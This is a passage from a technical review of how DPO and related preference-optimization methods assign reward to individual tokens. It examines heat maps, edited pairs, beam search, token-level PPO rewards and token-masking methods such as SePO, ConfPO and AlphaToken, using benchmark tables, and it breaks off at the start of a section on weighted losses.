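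The high rewards on line breaks may also come from the training data. Chen and colleagues sampled solutions from nine models, ranging from Llama-2-7B-Chat to Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. If the stronger models also use more line breaks, then line breaks predict correctness in these pairs, and DPO can learn to reward them. The same would apply to any formatting habit that differs between strong and weak models. A high reward on a line break would then accurately reflect the data but still be bad credit assignment. When both responses have the same number of line breaks with equal rewards, those rewards cancel in the margin, so they need not affect which response the model ranks higher.

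### Edited pairs

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak credit partly to pairs whose two responses were written independently. In their method, DPO-BMC, they prompt GPT-4 to correct the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide and changing only the undesirable parts. The corrected text becomes the new chosen response. The resulting pairs are much closer to the *Frankenstein* example, in which only the year differs.

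DPO-BMC also changes the loss. An edit-distance algorithm finds the tokens that differ between the two responses, and each of these gets a token weight of

$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right)$$

where $p$ is the policy's current probability for the token and $\delta$ is a cap, with the best results at about 3. All other tokens have a weight of 1. A differing token with probability 0.5 therefore counts three times as much as an unchanged one, and a differing token with probability 0.1 counts four times as much.

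The researchers tested the two changes separately on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Token weights only | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| Both | 22.4 | 16.8 |

Most of the gain in length-controlled win rate came from training on the edited pairs with the standard DPO loss. Training on these pairs also made answers about a quarter shorter, which helps explain why the win rate without length control barely changed.

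Similarity alone does not account for the improvement. Jiang and colleagues sorted the 60,000 original pairs by the edit distance between their responses, divided them into six groups, and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most similar responses had the lowest length-controlled score, 7.68, compared with 10.50 for the third group and 7.91 for the group with the least similar responses. Nearly identical responses can differ only in things that don't matter. GPT-4's corrections were meant to keep the differences that do matter, and they improved the score in all six groups. They also added GPT-4's writing to the training data, which may itself have helped.

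The heat map for the sorting problem after DPO-BMC training shows higher rewards on "descending order" and clear penalties on wrong tokens. Some of this contrast comes directly from the loss, which gives extra weight to tokens that differ between the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO and DPO-BMC heat maps look very different, but the two models rank whole responses almost equally well. On held-out pairs, the chosen response had the higher total reward 73.60% of the time with DPO-BMC and 72.19% with DPO.

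When Jiang and colleagues grouped the differing tokens of rejected responses into spans, the first token of a span usually had a low probability under the policy and the later ones had much higher probabilities. Once a model has written the first word of a wrong phrase, the rest becomes likely. A heat map may therefore show much of the credit for a wrong phrase on its first token, and a method that requires every token in the phrase to have a low reward will undercount the model's successes.

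### Changes during training

Heat maps usually come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. *Se-DPO* computed token rewards on 200 diagnostic samples at 15 checkpoints spaced evenly through a training run. The run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples, with a beta of 0.1.

Of the tokens whose absolute rewards were in the top fifth early in training, only 56% were still in the top fifth late in training. Chance alone would give 20%, so the early ranking partly predicts the late one. But nearly half of the tokens highlighted in an early heat map would not be highlighted in a late one.

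In the same run, token rewards tended to be less stable where the reference model was less certain of the next token. The researchers measured how much each token's reward varied across the second half of the checkpoints and compared this with the reference model's *entropy* at that position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly sure of one. The two measures had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

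The softmax can explain much of this, since the same change in a logit moves an uncertain token's log-probability much more than a nearly certain one's. Small random changes in the network would therefore change token rewards more where the model is uncertain. This alone could make a heat map highlight names, numbers and the openings of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. Factual errors also tend to occur in these places, so a heat map might appear to identify errors even if it reflected only the model's uncertainty.

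This explanation has two limits. The correlation was strongest among positions with small rewards and weaker among those with large ones, so uncertainty explains the large rewards less well. The variance between checkpoints can also include changes that aren't noise, such as a steady rise in a token's reward from 0.1 to 0.3 as the model learns a real preference.

### Whether the line breaks reflect early training

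*Se-DPO* uses these measurements to defend DPO's token rewards. It suggests that the odd credit on line breaks reflects an early stage of training rather than an inherent limitation, because the ranking settles only gradually. Its method computes token weights from the rewards as training proceeds, so it depends on the rewards becoming informative.

*Se-DPO* gives no breakdown by token type, so its measurements don't show that line breaks ranked high at the start or that they dropped out later. The top fifth of tokens could change by 44% while the line breaks stayed where they were.

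The heat maps that prompted the complaint probably don't come from early training either. Chen and colleagues trained their reward models for a full epoch, and their GSM8K data contained 45,364 pairs, more than 20 times the 2,000 samples in the *Se-DPO* run. The models and tasks differ, so the number of pairs is only a rough guide to training progress, but it gives no reason to treat the GSM8K models as unfinished.

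A ranking can also become stable without becoming correct. Each checkpoint's correlation with the final one must reach 1 at the end, because the final checkpoint is then being compared with itself. Late checkpoints will resemble one another if the learning rate falls towards zero, as it did in *Se-DPO*'s main experiments. The correlation would therefore rise in the same way even if the model had settled on rewarding line breaks.

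In *Se-DPO*'s poetry examples, the learned weights could be high on line breaks, which the paper attributes to the structure they carry. This suggests that high weights on line breaks are not always a mistake. A direct test of the early-training explanation would be to count how often line breaks appear among the highest rewards at each checkpoint, separately for poems, code, prose and maths.

### Beam search on a DPO policy

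If the policy's probabilities contain a Q-function, a search algorithm can use them to find better responses. Consider a search for the best next $K$ tokens, which adds up their step rewards and reference log-probabilities, and then adds the value of the state they lead to. Substituting the formula for the step reward makes the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \Big( R(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) \Big) + V(s_{K+1}) = V(x) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)$$

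The value of the prompt, $V(x)$, is the same for every candidate, so the best continuation is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. The search can be done without a separate reward model or value function. *Beam search*, a standard way to look for probable text, keeps a fixed number of partial responses, called beams, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable ones.

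Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on DPO policies trained with three values of beta. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Using five beams improved the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds text that scores well under the learned reward but isn't better.

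They also ran beam search on a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model trained for the same task with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. Two beams raised its win rate and shortened its summaries, while five and seven beams made both worse. This similarity is expected because the formula applies to any policy that is optimal for the RLHF objective. The gain from beam search is therefore not evidence of anything peculiar to DPO.

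Beam search tests token rewards only loosely, because it compares the total log-probabilities of partial responses. Suppose a policy should have rewarded the first word of a ten-word clause but rewards the tenth instead. If all the beams contain the whole clause when they are compared, their ranking is the same as if the reward had been placed correctly. The error matters only if it causes the search to drop a good beam before the later reward is counted. The results support the claim that the policy's probabilities rank partial summaries usefully, up to about five beams, but they provide little evidence about which words in a summary account for its rank.

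### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforcement learning makes more direct use of token rewards. In ordinary RLHF, PPO receives the reward model's score only at the last token, and has to work out which earlier tokens contributed to it. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, instead train a DPO model first and use its log-ratios to give PPO a reward at every token. For the current policy $\pi$, the reward at each position is

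$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The second term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. In the experiments, Zhong and colleagues also gave the last token a score for the whole response from a small reward model, to keep answers from becoming extremely long or short. They call the method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO).

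Their theoretical argument explains why rewards at every token should help. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and every response has $H$ tokens. With only a score for each complete response, a learner may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. Suppose instead that the learner receives token rewards equal to the log-probabilities of an ideal policy, and that the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under that policy. Once a partial response falls below this threshold, adding tokens cannot raise its probability, so the learner can discard every response that begins with it. The learner then needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1, H\}}$ tries. With two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, this is 4 tries instead of 8. The proof assumes that the token rewards are correct, so it shows the benefit of good credit but not that DPO provides it.

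For the experiments, Zhong and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and used UltraFeedback:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |

RTO also reached PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early.

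RTO and PPO differ in the total reward for a response as well as in which tokens receive it. PPO's score came from one 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a DPO model with a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model. Some of the gain could come from using two sources of reward, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a protection against over-optimization. To isolate the effect of token-level credit, one would add up the DPO rewards for each response and assign the whole sum to the last token, which would keep the total the same and change only its distribution.

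The formula also shows that the DPO rewards don't define a new goal by themselves. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$ and there is no additional score, the reference model cancels, and the expected total reward is

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{dpo}})$$

This is highest when the new policy is identical to the DPO model. PPO would then just reproduce a model the researchers already have. To improve on DPO, RTO needs something else, such as a different ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$, the score for the whole response, or an incomplete optimization that happens to stop at a better policy.

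### PRIME and the comparison with Q-RM

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) applies the idea to reasoning tasks with a method called PRIME. PRIME also computes token rewards from the log-ratio of two models, but it learns them from labels that mark a final answer as right or wrong, not from preference pairs. It keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new answers during reinforcement learning, which should help when the policy starts writing text unlike the original training data. PRIME is weaker evidence about DPO because its token rewards come from different labels and a different loss.

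Chen and colleagues tested DPO's token rewards against several alternatives, including their own, a Q-function reward model (Q-RM). Q-RM is a separate network that gives each token a score $Z$. Training compares the average score of the chosen response with that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q-RM}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left( \frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t \in y_w} Z_t - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t \in y_l} Z_t \right) - \gamma \right)$$

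Chen and colleagues aim to separate scoring text from generating it. DPO uses one set of probabilities for both, and they argue that a high-probability token may therefore receive a high reward even when it is wrong.

Q-RM treats $Z$ as a Q-function, but its loss doesn't force $Z$ to be one. In DPO, the token probabilities must add up to one in every state, and this determines how the optimal policy divides the reward among tokens. Q-RM's derivation starts with a similar constraint, then drops it as negligible on the assumption that an optimal policy is nearly deterministic at each token. Without the constraint, moving 0.5 from one token's score to another's in the same response leaves the loss unchanged. Any sensible credit must therefore come from the network's tendency to generalize across responses, as in an ordinary reward model.

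The main experiment used reward models that started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to train a much smaller policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It used both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by a reward. The table gives the average share of GSM8K and MATH problems that the policy solved with a single sampled answer.

| Source of the reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
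|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 46.74% | 48.58% |
| Log-ratio trained on right and wrong labels | 47.00% | 46.70% |
| DPO log-ratio | 48.03% | 47.55% |
| Q-RM | 52.59% | 53.28% |

The policy solved 45.33% of problems before reinforcement learning. Compared with the outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole response, DPO's token rewards did 1.3 points better with PPO and 1.0 point worse with REINFORCE, so they had no consistent advantage. The log-ratio reward trained on right and wrong labels, as in PRIME but without PRIME's updates during training, did no better. Q-RM led by about 5 to 7 points in every comparison.

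On AlpacaEval 2, the differences were smaller. With PPO, the length-controlled win rate was 25.76% using DPO's rewards and 26.05% using Q-RM's. With REINFORCE, it was 24.51% and 27.07%.

### Why a better policy is indirect evidence

Q-RM's better results don't establish that it assigns credit more accurately than DPO, though its heat maps seem to support this, because token and outcome rewards enter the training algorithms differently. With PPO, Chen and colleagues subtract a learned baseline from Q-RM's score and use the result directly as the advantage. Their standard PPO settings include a discount of 0.9 per token, which shrinks later rewards. If the outcome score arrives only at the last token, as is usual, it is reduced to about 0.003% of its size for a token 100 positions earlier. This put the outcome model at a serious disadvantage under PPO, but it can't fully explain Q-RM's better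 results, since Q-RM also did better with REINFORCE.

The researchers also standardized all rewards to a mean of zero before training. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which response ranks higher when each response has a single score, but it can when the algorithm adds up token rewards. If the average token reward is −0.01, subtracting it adds 0.01 to every token, so a response of 500 tokens gains 2.5 more than one of 250 tokens. Average DPO rewards are often negative, so standardization could have introduced a preference for longer answers if the researchers applied it token by token, as they did for Q-RM.

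Accuracy at ranking whole responses is an equally poor guide to how well a model assigns credit to tokens. On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, the outcome model chose correctly 87.21% of the time, the DPO model 84.67% and Q-RM 82.21%. Yet Q-RM's rewards trained the best policy. Ranking a pair depends only on each response's total or average score, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size, spread and timing of the rewards.

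Chen and colleagues also trained a reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions. With PPO, the policy reached at most 28.20% on MATH using these step rewards, against 31.60% using Q-RM. These scores don't establish which reward model assigns credit more accurately. Q-RM may identify wrong steps more accurately despite having been trained without human step labels, but the frequency of the rewards or the way PPO used them could also account for the difference.

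The noise experiment in *RED* also suggests that frequent rewards can speed up learning even if many of them are assigned to the wrong tokens, as long as the totals are right.

### What human-marked errors would add

A direct test of whether a model's token rewards locate errors needs an independent record of where the errors are. People would read responses that the model had not trained on and mark the words that are false, irrelevant or otherwise at fault. Researchers would then check whether the token rewards are lower on the marked words than elsewhere. This requires no further training, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can't affect the result.

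The number of tokens a heat map highlights affects how well it locates errors. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, four of them wrong, and a method flags the fifth of tokens with the lowest rewards. Even if the 40 flagged tokens include all four errors, the other 36 are false alarms. A random selection of 40 tokens would include 0.8 errors on average. Reporting both the errors found and the false alarms over many responses would give a measured rate instead of an impression from a heat map.

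The test also needs to control for uncertainty, because errors often fall on names, dates and numbers, where the reference model's entropy is high and token rewards vary most. Researchers could compare each marked token with correct tokens that have similar probability and entropy under the reference model. They could also run two baselines on the same responses. One would flag the tokens with the lowest probability under the reference model, and the other would score tokens with a DPO model trained on randomly swapped preference labels. If either baseline located errors as well as the real DPO model, the preference labels would not explain the real model's success.

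Even a perfect Q-function would not always give the lowest reward to the word a person marks as the error. In the *Frankenstein* example with a beta of 1, most of the penalty fell on the words that led up to the wrong year. Annotators could therefore mark both the error and the point at which the response became committed to it. For multi-token errors, scoring the whole phrase would make sense, since its first token may carry most of the penalty.

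Planted errors, as in the salary summary, remain useful because they allow a comparison at the same position. Researchers could plant hundreds of them, from absurd salaries to dates that are wrong by a year, along with equally surprising but harmless changes. They could then test whether the result holds for mistakes that models actually make. For mathematics, they could use PRM800K to run a version of this test by adding up the token rewards within each step of a solution and checking whether the steps that people marked as wrong have the lowest totals.

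## Training on part of the tokens

Heat maps show a model that has already learned from every token. Researchers can also leave some tokens out of the loss, train a new policy and measure how well it performs. They usually do this with a mask that gives each token a weight of one or zero. The policy still uses the zero-weight tokens as context for later ones, but the loss no longer directly raises or lowers their probabilities.

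### What a successful subset proves

If a policy trained on half the tokens does as well as one trained on all of them, that half was enough, but the other half might have been enough too. For example, if 101 tokens each give an independent hint about which response is better, and each hint is right 60% of the time, then no token matters more than any other. A majority vote over all 101 is still right about 98% of the time, and a vote over any 51 of them is right about 93% of the time.

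A mask also changes training by reducing the number of tokens in the loss, whichever tokens it keeps. In plain DPO with a beta of 0.1, 200 chosen tokens can produce a margin of 2 if each becomes about 10% more likely. If the mask keeps only 80 of them, each must become about 28% more likely, so the kept tokens move further from the reference model before the pair's gradient shrinks. In a loss that averages over tokens, such as SimPO's, dropping 60% of the tokens multiplies the coefficient on the rest by 2.5. Either change could help a run whose beta or learning rate was badly set.

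Deletion experiments therefore need the random control of equal size that the sufficiency claim requires, and a run on the discarded tokens alone to test whether the model could have learned anything from them.

### Scoring tokens with a small DPO model

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* introduced a method called SePO, which uses DPO's own token rewards to choose the tokens. The researchers fine-tune a small model on example conversations, then train it with DPO to get what they call an oracle. Each token in the preference data receives the score

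$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where the base model is the small model before DPO. This is the token reward without the factor of beta. SePO keeps the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one, usually 30% of each. A larger policy then trains on these tokens with a loss that, like SimPO's, averages log-probabilities and needs no reference model. The small and large models must share a tokenizer.

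Part of the motivation came from 1,000 samples in which GPT-4 assigned a reward to every token. In chosen responses, the top 35.6% of tokens received 80% of the reward. The reward was therefore concentrated, but in more than "a few tokens".

In the main experiments, oracle models of about one billion parameters selected the UltraFeedback tokens used to train five policies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

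| Policy | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO, 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 | 5.72 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 | 12.78 | 11.8 | 14.27 |
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.26 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 3.55 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.58 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 8.4 | 13.72 | 16.4 | 17.53 |

The researchers also varied the share of tokens used from 10% to 90% on each side. The 7B model's score rose from 8.37 at 10% to 14.8 at 50%, then stayed around 14.7. For TinyLLaMA, training on 30% was about as good as training on nearly everything. These results support the claim that training on some of the tokens is enough, but they undermine the idea that dropping the others produced the gain. With 90% of the tokens, the 7B model still scored about a point higher than with SimPO. Unless the last tenth of the tokens is unusually harmful, that advantage must come from something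 else, such as the form of the loss or its tuning.

Keeping more tokens from the chosen response generally helped more than keeping more from the rejected one. For TinyLLaMA, raising the share of rejected tokens kept from 10% to 90% lowered the score at four of the five chosen-token shares. The added rejected tokens were ones the oracle scored higher, so the loss was pushing down the probability of wording that was better by the oracle's measure.

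The 2024 version of the paper does not test random or inverse selection, and its oracle experiments are the nearest substitute. When Pythia models of different sizes selected tokens for the 6.9B policy, the policy scored about 5.7 with the 70-million-parameter oracle, 13 with the 410-million-parameter oracle, and about 14.8 with the 1.4-billion-parameter oracle. The lowest of these scores is barely above the policy's starting score of 5.0. An oracle trained on less than 40% of the data left TinyLLaMA worse than before training. The choice of tokens clearly matters in this setup, but a weak oracle might select systematically bad tokens, so its results cannot replace a test of random selection.

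On HH-RLHF, an older dataset of lower quality, DPO reduced LLaMA2-Chat-13B's Arena-Hard score from 12.0 to 10.63, while SePO raised it to 13.63. The researchers suggest that selecting tokens keeps the policy from fitting harmful patterns in the data. But training on any 30% of the tokens might also reduce how much the policy learns from bad data.

SePO did less well on maths and coding, where it had the best MT-Bench score in only 40% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the logic of a solution.

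### Keeping the tokens the policy finds improbable

ConfPO has a simpler rule. It computes the average probability of the tokens in a response and keeps only the tokens at or below that average. The reward of a response becomes

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = \{t : \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \bar{p}\}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. SimPO's reward is the same with every token in $S$. Training already computes these probabilities, so the rule needs no oracle and no additional pass through the network. The selection changes as the policy changes. About 40% of tokens qualified at the start of training, rising to 45% for Mistral-7B and 49% for Llama-3-8B.

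*ConfPO* compares the rule with SimPO on four models. The base models first went through supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO | ConfPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

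ConfPO did better in every comparison. Its length-controlled gains range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, but each AlpacaEval win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so none of these gains is conclusive on its own. Tuning may explain part of them, because the researchers searched over beta and the target margin for ConfPO but trained SimPO with the settings from its original paper. The largest gain, a rise in Llama-3-8B's plain win rate from 25.7 to 32.7, came with answers about 50% longer.

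The researchers also applied the mask to DPO's token rewards. The length-controlled score rose from 18.1 to 23.3 for Mistral and from 25.4 to 29.4 for Llama. They took the DPO baselines from public checkpoints, so these comparisons do not isolate the mask's effect either.

### How much the ConfPO rule changes

Low-probability tokens already dominate the logit gradient, because the norm of a token's gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Suppose a response has ten tokens, six with probability 0.97 and four with probability 0.35. The average is 0.722, so ConfPO keeps the four tokens below it and drops the other six. The dropped tokens account for only about 6% of the summed gradient norm at the logits.

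The rule should therefore leave the direction of the update mostly unchanged. Yang and colleagues similarly found that in reinforcement learning, updating only the least probable tokens changed the model in nearly the same way as updating all of them.

The selection has a larger effect on the average log-probability, which in the ten-token example is −0.44 over all tokens and −1.05 over the four that remain. Differences between responses also grow, which changes how quickly a pair's coefficient shrinks. This may be why ConfPO generally worked best with a lower beta and a higher target margin than SimPO. A token in the chosen response also drops out of the loss once its probability rises above the average, which limits how far training raises its probability.

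Neither of ConfPO's controls matches the amount of gradient in the tokens it selects. A random selection of the same size scored 23.3 for Mistral and 24.0 for Llama, below SimPO's 27.1 and 27.0. But a random 40% of the ten-token response would contain, on average, only 40% of its improbable tokens. The control therefore shows that ConfPO's selection is better than chance, but not whether the improbable tokens are better because they carry more information about the preference or because the softmax gives them larger gradients.

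Training only on the high-probability tokens improved win rate little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. But the policy learned to rank the training pairs accurately by those tokens, so they contained enough information to tell the responses apart. *ConfPO*'s conclusion that they carry limited preference information is therefore too strong.

Such training might fail because a token with probability 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 in log-probability. A policy trained only on such tokens therefore has to widen the margin mainly by making predictable rejected tokens less likely. Many of these are the second halves of words or the obvious next word in a phrase, and suppressing them could damage the model's writing. A token leaves the set once it falls below the average, which limits the damage but doesn't make the training useful.

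### The KL budget

*ConfPO* also claims that training on selected tokens makes better use of the KL budget, which is how far a policy moves from its starting point. The researchers trained models with different hyperparameters and plotted each one's performance against its divergence. Moving further improves performance at first and then reduces it, which researchers call over-optimization. ConfPO's curve was above SimPO's for both base models. The paper suggests that training on every token uses some of the divergence on tokens that don't matter.

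Comparing models at equal divergence is a better test than comparing their best scores, because it accounts for the possibility that a mask only slows training. But the explanation is doubtful, since high-probability tokens receive little direct gradient and should add little to the divergence. The plot also has no curve for the random selection. The researchers write that the effect on over-optimization needs further theoretical analysis.

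### Keeping only the opening

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by position instead. They cut both responses in each pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and kept the original label. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the shortened pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset. They also trained separate reward models, starting from Gemma-2B, on three datasets and measured how often each model ranked the pairs in RewardBench correctly.

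| Part kept | DPO, length-controlled win rate | DPO, plain win rate | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.90 | 23.92 | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 25.19 | 24.15 | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 24.85 | 23.57 | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 23.51 | 23.43 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 21.13 | 20.96 | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

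The models did about as well when trained on half of each response as when trained on all of it. The DPO comparison is a weak test, however, because training on full responses raised Llama's length-controlled score by only 3.45 points, from 21.45. Training on the first quarter did not raise it at all.

The reward-model totals also hide large shifts. On Skywork, cutting responses to 40% reduced accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs from 80.7% to 70.4% but raised it on the reasoning pairs from 70.4% to 81.0%, so the total barely changed.

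Language models write from left to right, so the pattern might have come from machine-written data. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the reward-model experiment with SHP, a dataset of human-written responses. Accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 70.6% with half and 67.1% with a quarter.

An opening can predict a label without being the reason for it. In the paper's example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and each answer states its conclusion in the first sentence, so the wrong answer's error is in its opening. In other responses, a clear first paragraph may only indicate a capable writer who will also get the later details right. The Q-function derivation allows for this because the optimal token rewards also credit an opening for what is likely to follow.

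Cutting both responses by the same percentage also preserves their relative length, which is an unwanted clue to which one was chosen. If the chosen response had 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, keeping half of each leaves 200 and 100, so the chosen response is still twice as long. A model that had learned to prefer longer responses would still favor the chosen one nearly as often as before the cut.

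Qi and colleagues found further evidence in a trained DPO model, whose divergence from its reference model was highest at the early tokens and fell as the response went on. They also let the DPO model write the first part of a response and the reference model write the rest. This gave a better balance of reward and divergence than blending the two models' probabilities at every token. Early choices constrain what follows, so both results could arise even if the training signal were spread over the whole response. Qi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, including limits in DPO's ability to learn from later tokens.

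None of these experiments keeps only the last half of the response, or a random half, so the truncation results don't show whether openings play a special role or any half would work as well.

### Weights that decay with position

A gentler version of truncation multiplies each token's contribution by a weight that shrinks with its position, such as $\gamma^{t-1}$ with $\gamma$ slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the first 50 tokens of a 200-token response hold about 65% of the total weight. Unlike truncation by percentage, this decay ignores the length of the response. Token 400 of a 1,000-token response has a weight of about 0.0003, although truncation to the first 50% would keep it.

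Decay also limits the influence of length, because the weights add up to less than 50 however long the response is. In a 200-token response they add up to about 49 instead of 200, which reduces the total coefficient by a factor of four. An experiment on decay would therefore need to adjust beta or the learning rate to compensate. The natural control is the same weights in reverse order, with the largest at the end.

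### Valuing local and downstream effects

Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, choose tokens by estimating how much each one's update would help on other examples. They hold out 32 examples from training and compute the gradient of the loss on them. If a token's gradient points in a similar direction, a small step on that token should also reduce the held-out loss. The value of a token is

$$\Phi(y_t) = \langle g_t, g_{\text{val}} \rangle + \lambda \langle g_t, g_{\text{drift}} \rangle$$

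Here $g_t$ is the token's gradient and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the held-out examples. The drift term favors tokens whose updates pull the parameters back towards the reference model, with more weight on the parameters that most affect that model's predictions. It is zero at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical.

The gradient $g_t$ has a local part, which comes from predicting the token itself, and a downstream part, which reflects the token's role as context for up to 32 later tokens. *AlphaToken* approximates the downstream part from the later tokens' attention to the token. It then trains on the half of the tokens with the highest scores and masks the losses of the rest. A masked token remains in the context, so the losses of later tokens still send gradients through its position. The score therefore includes a downstream effect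 that masking doesn't remove.

For DPO, Liu and colleagues compute the pair's coefficient from all the tokens and apply the mask only to the update. This deletes tokens more cleanly than ConfPO does, because dropping a token in ConfPO also changes the margin.

They compared the methods on three models trained on UltraFeedback. In each cell, the first number is the average of the plain AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates, and the second is the average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

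| Model | DPO | ConfPO | SePO | AlphaToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1 / 40.2 | 15.1 / 40.5 | 15.9 / 38.6 | 17.6 / 41.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 / 43.6 | 26.7 / 44.3 | 26.6 / 42.7 | 29.6 / 44.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 32.1 / 60.8 | 33.8 / 61.5 | 34.0 / 60.2 | 36.7 / 62.3 |

All three selection methods beat DPO on preferences, but SePO lost more general ability than DPO on every model. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't guarantee less damage to what the model already knew. The ConfPO figures call for some caution because *AlphaToken* describes ConfPO as reducing the weight of uncertain signals, but ConfPO keeps the uncertain tokens. Liu and colleagues do say they followed the official implementations.

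The main text reports equal-size controls for supervised fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B on code. The overall score, which averages coding and general ability, was 56.2 after training on the top half of the tokens, 48.8 on a random half and 42.6 on the bottom half. Training on all tokens gave 52.0, and the score before fine-tuning was 43.3. Using only the local part of the value gave 54.7, so the downstream part appears to help despite the mismatch with the mask.

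### Redundancy in the discarded tokens

| Selection | Random tokens, same share | Discarded tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| SePO | None in the 2024 version | None in the 2024 version |
| ConfPO | Worse than all tokens | Little or no gain |
| Opening of the response | None | None |
| AlphaToken, fine-tuning on code | Worse than all tokens | Slightly worse than no fine-tuning |

ConfPO's random control, which trained on a random selection of fewer than half the tokens, gives the most direct measure of redundancy in preference training. Mistral's length-controlled score was 4.84 before preference training, 27.1 after SimPO on all tokens, and 23.3 after training on the random selection. Training on the random selection therefore produced 83% of the full gain for Mistral and 85% for Llama.

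Training on either of two quite different subsets can also be enough. The tokens that ConfPO keeps are spread almost evenly over the response, so about half of them fall in its first half. If ConfPO keeps 45% of a response and truncation keeps the first 50%, only about 22% of the response's tokens are in both selections. The studies used different models and data, but it is hard to argue that each method found the only tokens that matter.

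*AlphaToken* offers evidence that discarded tokens can still be useful. When Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on code, training on more of the tokens kept improving its coding performance, even beyond the top half, but reduced its general ability. The overall score was therefore highest at 50%.

A stricter control for ConfPO would draw its random tokens from among the improbable ones. Researchers could train on a random half of ConfPO's selection and compare it with the full selection at equal divergence from the starting model. If the two did equally well, even the improbable tokens would be largely redundant. Researchers could also train on a different selection with the same distribution of probabilities, such as the improbable tokens that an oracle scores as irrelevant. If that selection did clearly worse than ConfPO's, it would be evidence that the tokens' content matters and not just the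 size of their gradients.

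## Weighted losses and weights from outside the policy

A mask either keeps a token or drops it, while weights can keep every token and count some more than others. For example, a date might count three times as much as an ordinary word. The weights may come from the policy itself or from another source, such as a second model or a comparison of the two responses. In either case, they enter the same loss and cause the same difficulty in its derivation.

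### The weighted loss

The weighted loss multiplies each token reward by a weight $w_t$ before adding:

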